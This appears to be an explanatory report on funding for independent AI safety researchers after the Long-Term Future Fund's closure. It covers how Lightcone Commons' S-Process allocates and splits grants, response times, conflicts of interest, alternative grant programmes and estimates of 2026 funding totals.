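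Grantmakers may also be slow to change their minds. A researcher finds out that a popular method has stopped working when their own experiment fails, but a grantmaker may hear about it months later, perhaps from an applicant with reason to play it down. By then the grantmaker may have funded several people to use the method and encouraged others to try it, which makes the mistake more uncomfortable to admit. In a field that changes as fast as AI safety, a few months' delay could waste a lot of money.

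Parikh, who had worked full-time at EA Funds for years, readily admits that dedicated staff are better at getting through large numbers of small grants and at working with the people who process them. His argument is most convincing for large, unusual bets. It is least convincing for small grants such as six-month stipends, which are what most independent researchers request.

One argument for full-time staff is that a fund can lose projects by deciding slowly. A researcher who hears nothing for three months may take another job or start a doctorate. The LTFF's delays showed that part-time managers put grants aside when their main jobs get busy. A full-time team can answer emails, chase missing documents and warn applicants when a decision will be late. It can also follow up on past grants and learn from its mistakes, which the LTFF's managers rarely had time to do.

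The Centre's best evidence is the Animal Welfare Fund, which has a full-time chair, Karolina Sarek. Zach and Oscar report that the fund raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. It also published a three-year strategy and began looking for projects to fund instead of waiting for applications. This is good evidence that a full-time leader can raise money, but it doesn't show whether the grants got better or applicants heard back sooner.

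A fund could combine the two approaches by having full-time staff handle small requests and ask working researchers about difficult ones. Lundin has helped to found an organisation, so he has more experience of that work than Parikh's typical grantmaker. For a mathematical proposal he would probably need an outside opinion, as most of the LTFF's managers did. Paying experts for a few hours of advice would be much cheaper than employing them, though they would need to reply on time.

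### How to settle it

The question of speed should be easy to answer. *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*, a 2024 report from one of the LTFF's sister funds, gives a median response time of 27 days and an average of 42. For grants that the fund paid, the median turnaround was 57 days and the average 61. Turnaround matters more to an individual than response time, because a grant can't cover rent until it is paid. If the Transformative AI Fund published these four figures separately for individuals and organisations, along with the share of applicants who waited more than eight weeks, outsiders could compare it with the LTFF within a year.

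Judgement is much harder to measure, but the closure has created an unusual opportunity to do so. The LTFF's managers may forward applications they have rejected to Lundin's team, which could end up funding some of them. If several of those projects turned out very well, that would be evidence that Lundin's full-time staff had seen something the LTFF's part-time experts missed. Parikh also writes, in a passage that appears to be left over from a draft, that Lundin will make recommendations on the managers' share of the money and the managers will make the final decision. If both sides ranked the same applications before seeing each other's choices, someone who didn't know the rankings could assess the projects after two years, and the results would show whose favourites had done better.

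Such a comparison would need many grants, because both sides expect most projects to achieve little and a few to achieve a great deal. Suppose a fund chooses well enough that each grant has a 1 in 50 chance of being a great success. After 50 grants, it would still have a 36% chance of having had no great successes, and would then look worse than a careless fund that got lucky once. Counting more modest results, such as whether the researcher finished the work and whether an independent expert thought it sound, would give an answer sooner.

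Giving What We Can's evaluation will come too early to cover most of this. By early 2027, the new fund may have published one or two reports, which should be enough to show how quickly it replies. But a researcher who receives a six-month grant in November 2026 will not finish until May 2027.

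## After the closure: Lightcone Commons and other open applications

Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new platform, received the open LTFF applications that applicants had agreed to share. It is not itself a fund. Funders can join or leave at any time, so the money available in each round depends on who takes part.

### One application for several funders

According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply*, applicants answer four questions, covering their work, what they would do with funding, who is involved and the practical details. They can answer the first three in any form. They can also keep editing after they submit, which helps people who have to apply with little more than a plan, because they can add any good results they get while waiting.

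Charities, companies and individuals from any country can apply. Lightcone Commons decides whether an individual's work counts as charitable and, if it does, provides fiscal sponsorship. If it doesn't, funders who are not restricted to charitable grants can still pay for it. The main exceptions are applicants in Russia and India, where the organisers have found it almost impossible to send money.

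Lightcone Commons also imports applications from Manifund and from grantmaking.ai, a public database of AI safety projects that need money. Evaluators can recommend people who never applied. Ought sponsors a separate Epistemics Fund, and people who apply to it through Lightcone Commons automatically enter the standard round too. Sharing applications saves researchers from rewriting the same plan for each funder, but it also means that one badly written application can fail with all of them at once.

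Every funder and evaluator on the platform can see an application by default. They can show it to outside referees, and Lightcone Commons warns that they may also say publicly that someone applied. This is more private than a Manifund page, but the readers may include AI company employees. One of the platform's evaluators expects many new donors to be people who can sell shares when Anthropic and OpenAI go public (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Introducing Lightcone Commons*). Applicants can leave out sensitive details and ask evaluators to contact them directly.

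### From the Survival and Flourishing Fund to Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons allocates money through the S-Process, which combines the priorities of several funders and evaluators into one set of grants and splits the cost. The process comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn has financed since 2019. Tallinn was a founding engineer at Skype and an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic. He is now one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, according to *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026).

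Tallinn wanted advice from people who disagreed with each other, so the fund recruits evaluators, whom it calls recommenders. The S in "S-Process" stands for "simulation", because everyone can try out many ways of delegating the money before settling on one. Six recommenders took part in the second half of 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, was also a funder (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Two years later there were twelve, in three groups. The main group covered the fund's general priorities, while the other two looked for projects that would protect freedom or help people with little power, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) and Shapira.

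Habryka's team helped develop the software and also used it for Lightspeed Grants, an earlier grant programme. According to Lightcone Commons, the two programmes have used it to distribute more than $100 million in total.

By 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had more applications than its recommenders could handle. Mowshowitz, who has taken part four times, says that more than 200 remained even after a first filter. Recommenders were supposed to spend about 30 hours on the round, or nine minutes per application if they held no meetings. He spent longer, sometimes several times longer, and still could not keep track of them all. A year earlier, in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025), he had similarly warned donors that he had been forced to rely on rules of thumb.

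Lightcone Commons lets its evaluators ignore applications outside their field. It expects them to spend 40 to 50 hours getting started and another 20 to 30 on each round, and gives them AI tools to help with the reading. It has also dropped the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rule that a project normally needs a small "speculation grant" from one of a chosen group of people before it can compete on equal terms. That rule puts unknown applicants at a disadvantage, though the Fund's recommenders can make exceptions.

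An evaluator who knows a subject can now spend an hour on a proposal that would once have received nine minutes. A screening team reads every proposal, but nobody has to evaluate one that falls between the evaluators' fields, so a researcher with an unusual idea still needs at least one evaluator to take an interest.

### Six steps to a grant

A round works as follows:

1. The screening team reads each application when it arrives and tags it, so that evaluators can find the ones they are competent to judge.
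2. Each evaluator writes a funding order, which shows where they would put the first dollar, the next and so on if they were the only funder.
3. Each funder writes an order too, which can include evaluators as well as projects. A funder might entrust the first $500,000 to one evaluator and divide the rest between that person and a second.
4. The software combines the orders and splits the cost of each project among the people who want to pay for it.
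5. Funders look at the result and can change their budgets or their orders. If one of them does, the others get a chance to respond, and the round ends only when all of them approve.
6. Funders then have two months to send the money. Lightcone Commons bars anyone who fails to pay and tries to find a replacement, but does not guarantee the grant.

A funding order contains more information than a ranking because the first $30,000 given to a project usually does more good than the next $30,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks recommenders to express this as a marginal value function, which gives the value of one more dollar to a project at each level of funding.

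Suppose an evaluator thinks the best use of money is $30,000 for a theorist's next six months. The second best is $50,000 for a small research group, and the third is another $30,000 for the theorist's following six months. If funders entrust the evaluator with $60,000, the theorist and the group get $30,000 each. If they provide $100,000, each gets $50,000. The evaluator doesn't have to know the budget in advance, which is useful because funders may change it until the last day.

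In the second case, the theorist gets enough for ten months rather than six or twelve. Applicants should therefore explain what they could do with only part of the money they requested, as Le did on Manifund.

### How two funders split the bill

When two funders want to support the same project, they pay in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose funder A has $2 million and wants a project to receive up to $100,000, while funder B has $1 million and wants it to receive up to $150,000. Both want to fund the first $100,000, so A pays two-thirds of it and B pays one-third. Only B wants the project to receive more, so B pays the remaining $50,000.

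| | Funder A | Funder B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | $66,667 | $33,333 | $100,000 |
| Next $50,000 | – | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Grant | $66,667 | $83,333 | $150,000 |
| Evaluator's fee (2%) | $1,333 | $1,667 | $3,000 |
| Platform's fee (3%) | $2,000 | $2,500 | $4,500 |
| Total cost | $70,000 | $87,500 | $157,500 |

The fees come on top of the grant, so the project receives the full $150,000. Together, the fees equal the 5% that Manifund asks its large donors to add.

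The limits apply to the project's total funding, not to each funder's share. A would have paid $100,000 alone, so sharing saves A $33,333 and leaves that money for other projects.

But A could save even more by pretending not to care about the project. If A set its limit at zero, B would pay the whole $150,000, A would keep its $66,667, and the project would get as much as before. If B also set its limit at zero, the project would get nothing. Chen noticed the same problem among Manifund's regrantors.

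The S-Process leaves this temptation in place but makes cheating easier to notice, since the other funders can see A's order and change their own before the round ends. Mowshowitz thinks nobody can gain much by gaming the system without making it obvious, and says the Survival and Flourishing Fund has been good at excluding people who try. Excluding them may be harder on a platform that wants many new funders. Twelve recommenders advising one donor soon get to know each other's opinions, but when a stranger ranks a popular project low, the others may not be able to tell whether the stranger is gaming the system or dislikes the project.

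### Waiting for a round

Applicants to Lightcone Commons know roughly when they will get a decision, which LTFF applicants often did not. The first round's deadline was 22 August 2026, with decisions expected around 22 October. The organisers plan a round every three months, and applicants who missed the August deadline would hear around 22 January.

Lightcone Commons takes two months to answer an application sent just before a deadline and five months to answer one sent just after. Payment should follow within another month. The LTFF's median reply took 29 days in 2022–23, and even its average of 54 days was slightly shorter than the best case at Lightcone Commons. To avoid a gap, a researcher on a six-month grant would need to apply by a deadline at least three months before the money runs out. Someone who narrowly misses that deadline could go without income for three months.

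For people who cannot wait, Lightcone Commons has direct grantors, who work much like Manifund's regrantors except that the next round can repay them. Suppose a researcher asks for $30,000 and a direct grantor provides $10,000 at once. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the round later allocates $30,000 to the project, the first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget and the researcher receives the other $20,000.
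- If it allocates only $6,000, all of that goes to the grantor, who is still $4,000 short, and the researcher gets nothing more.
- If it allocates nothing, the researcher keeps the $10,000 and the grantor has that much less to give to the next person.

This resembles the Manifund reader's proposal that large funders repay small early ones. A grantor who correctly predicts what the round will support can reuse the same $10,000 every three months. Grantors who back unpopular ideas will run out of money unless a funder tops up their budgets. The organisers encourage funders to repay part of a grant when the project narrowly missed being funded, and to give more to grantors whose choices turn out well.

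The organisers planned few direct grants for the first round. In later rounds, they want most successful applicants to receive at least part of their money within two weeks of applying. If they manage that, Lightcone Commons will pay out much faster than the LTFF did. Until then, it is a poor choice for someone who needs money within a month.

### The first round

By mid-November 2026, Lightcone Commons had decided its first-round grants and published a report on them, so the decisions came at most about three weeks after the target date.

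The organisers had expected funders to give between $15 million and $25 million. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were two of the largest funders, and the LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund planned to contribute about $2 million each. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna also provide most of Coefficient Giving's money, so an applicant whom Coefficient Giving had turned down could still receive Moskovitz's money on the advice of evaluators who did not work there.

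For independent researchers, how the round's money was divided matters more than the total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund made 89 grants worth about $35 million in 2025, an average of $393,000 each. $20 million would pay for about 51 grants of that size, or about 526 at the LTFF's 2023–24 average of $38,000. The figures to look for in the report are therefore the number of grantees who were individuals and the median grant those individuals received.

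### Friends, fees and anonymous evaluators

Evaluators on the platform will often know the applicants, just as Manifund's regrantors do. Astral Codex Ten is a blog that runs its own grant programme, and its *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) lists "complicated conflicts of interest" among the reasons for turning down good ideas. Rejecting such applications protects the donors, but the applicant loses a grant because of whom they know.

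By default, every funder and evaluator in Lightcone Commons can see every funding order, and evaluators can question each other's reasoning in writing or in recorded debates. Funders can bring their own evaluators and stop following anyone they distrust. The founding post, *Lightcone Commons*, promises that nobody can veto another funder's grant, so an evaluator with a grudge can withhold a recommendation but can't stop others from making one.

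These protections depend on funders noticing the problem. The organisers suggest that funders who don't yet trust any evaluator set aside about ten hours to read the evaluators' work. In that time, a funder could easily spot a weak argument but might never find out that two people used to live together. Applicants are in a worse position because they can see the discussion only if an evaluator makes it public.

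Anonymity makes conflicts of interest harder to find. Three of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's twelve recommenders in 2025 did not want their names published. Lightcone Commons also lets evaluators use pseudonyms, though it expects funders to trust pseudonymous evaluators less. Anonymous evaluators can criticise a well-connected organisation without losing friends, but they can also recommend a friend without outsiders knowing about the friendship. The platform could keep most of this freedom to criticise, and lose less information about conflicts, if someone who knew the evaluators' identities checked their declared connections to applicants.

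The way Lightcone Commons pays evaluators may also discourage small grants. An evaluator who directs $1 million earns $20,000, whether the money goes to two organisations or to 64 people who each need $15,520, as Le did. Assessing 64 people takes far longer, so an evaluator who wanted to earn the most per hour would look for larger projects. Reputation could partly offset this, since an evaluator who finds good unknown researchers should attract more funders. Lightcone Commons says that many of the most effective grants are small. Paying a fixed amount for each assessment, plus a smaller percentage, would remove much of the incentive to favour large projects.

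Habryka runs the platform, personally chooses any evaluators the funders do not bring themselves, and is a manager of the LTFF, which contributed to the first round. If the funders cannot agree on the final grants, he can broker a compromise or remove a funder. His organisation earns 3% of whatever the funders give, about $600,000 on a $20 million round. A reader of Mowshowitz's post found it odd that an organisation whose own yearly fundraising had seemed so precarious should coordinate everyone else's donations. None of this shows bad judgement, and the funders can leave, but a researcher who has fallen out with Habryka would be sensible to apply elsewhere as well.

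### Other places to apply

Manifund's regrantors and the Transformative AI Fund are the closest substitutes for a small LTFF grant. Several other programmes accept individuals, though some provide only part of what a researcher needs.

BlueDot Impact has trained people in AI safety since 2022 and began making grants in 2026. It offers fast grants to individuals and new projects, and planned to increase its grantmaking tenfold, from $400,000 to about $4 million. That would fund about 257 requests the size of Le's, which makes BlueDot one of the better options for someone who needs a few months of funding.

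Grantmaking.ai opened a $1 million round in the summer for projects that reduce existential risk from AI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441*. The round could fund 20 to 200 projects, with grants of $5,000 to $50,000 each. Anyone can review a project, so applicants may get useful criticism even if no donor funds them. The priority deadline was 13 July, about a month before the LTFF announced its closure.

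Astral Codex Ten funded 42 of 654 applications to ACX Grants in 2025, or 6.4%, about a third of the LTFF's acceptance rate in 2023–24. The programme covers many subjects besides AI, so a safety researcher may compete with people who work on medicine or housing.

The Alignment Project, which UK AISI created, makes larger grants, typically between £50,000 and £1 million, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Renaissance Philanthropy administers OpenAI's contribution. The lower figure is roughly four times what Le requested and could fund one researcher for a year, but someone who needs $10,000 to test an idea would have to apply elsewhere. The project covers economics, cryptography and game theory as well as computer science, which makes it attractive to theorists whom most fellowships overlook.

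OpenAI's $7.5 million is about 22% of the Alignment Project's total of more than £27 million. The company says it has no influence over the selection, and the British government institute's existing process decides who gets the money. That is a better safeguard than a fellowship inside the company, although applicants who criticise OpenAI may still wonder what would happen to the programme if the company did not contribute again.

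The Foresight Institute offers grants, office space and compute at its centres in San Francisco and Berlin, and applicants can ask for any combination of the three. Its latest application deadline was 31 October 2026. It prefers people who will work at one of the centres in person, so the programme mainly suits researchers who live nearby.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, provides only compute. It offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its model-training service, to people doing safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests several topics, such as whether training can make a model better at defending computer systems without making it much better at attacking them. The maximum grant would cover Le's compute budget for more than eight years, but she couldn't use it for rent. The credits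 are most useful to someone who already has an income, or to a SPAR mentor with several mentees who need to run experiments.

| Programme | Amount | Timing | Main condition or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Commons | Depends on the funders | 2 to 5 months for a decision | Almost impossible to pay people in Russia or India |
| BlueDot Impact | – | Fast grants | New projects and individuals in AI safety |
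| grantmaking.ai | $5,000 to $50,000 | Priority deadline 13 July 2026 | Must aim to reduce existential risk from AI |
| ACX Grants | – | – | 6.4% accepted in 2025 |
| Alignment Project | Typically £50,000 to £1 million | – | Alignment research |
| Foresight Institute | – | Deadline 31 October 2026 | Prefers people who work at its centres |
| Thinking Machines | Up to $50,000 in credits | – | Safety research on open-weight models |

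The Survival and Flourishing Fund also continues separately from Lightcone Commons. It planned to give away $20 million to $40 million in its 2026 round, but applicants had to submit by 22 April and the fund did not plan to announce its recommendations until sometime between September and November.

### Small grants and the largest budgets

Nearly all AI safety money goes through funders that rarely deal with individuals. The figures below are rough. Some come from published grants and others from plans, and several of the 2026 figures are projected from data for part of the year.

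| Funder | Given in 2025 | Average grant in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1.8 million | $1 billion | Estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | – | $350 million | First half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | – | $250 million | Guess from a $1 billion plan for all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | – | $100 million | The funder's stated plan |
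| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $393,000 | $30 million | Middle of the announced range |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $370,000 | $20 million | Estimate |
| Lightcone Commons | None | – | $20 million | Forecast for the first round |
| Manifund | $6 million | $26,000 | $6 million | First half of the year, doubled |
| BlueDot Impact | None | – | $4 million | Planned tenfold increase |

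Coefficient Giving's 2025 figures include only the AI safety grants it has published, so its true total was probably higher. Longview mostly advises other donors, and its figure counts money it directed rather than owned. Doubling its figure for the first six months is also risky, because one very large donation could account for much of the growth. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is the weakest, since nobody outside the foundation can tell how much of the $1 billion will go to AI safety.

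The 2026 figures total about $1.8 billion, though some money is counted twice because funders also give to each other. Lightcone Commons, Manifund and BlueDot, the three funders in the table most open to requests for a few months' income, account for $30 million, or 1.7%. Not all of that $30 million will go to individuals. Coefficient Giving will also fund some individuals through its career grants.

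Karnofsky named staff time as the scarce resource in 2015, and it still explains much of the gap. Coefficient Giving has about 70 people working on AI safety grants, so to give away $1 billion a year, each of them has to give away about $14 million, the equivalent of 920 requests like Le's. Yet 1% of that amount would pay 100 independent researchers $100,000 each. A large foundation that wanted to support them could give the $10 million to a smaller funder, much as Open Philanthropy supported the LTFF by matching donations to it.

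The funders also depend on some of the same assets. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund's co-founder Chen asks how likely it is that the value or revenue of the leading AI companies will fall by around 80% within two years. One person he consulted had got an estimate of 10% from Claude and thought the true figure might be higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI, as are the company employees and the OpenAI Foundation. If giving also fell by 80%, it would drop from $1.8 billion to about $360 million, less than Coefficient Giving alone gave in 2025.

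Another person Chen consulted suggested that this might not matter much, because AI would presumably be advancing more slowly and extra safety funding would be less valuable. That may be true for the field, but researchers in the middle of a project would still need to pay their rent. After FTX collapsed, grantees could apply to Open Philanthropy, whose money came from a different source. Today, applying to several funders protects a researcher against one evaluator's poor judgement but much less against a fall in AI share prices.
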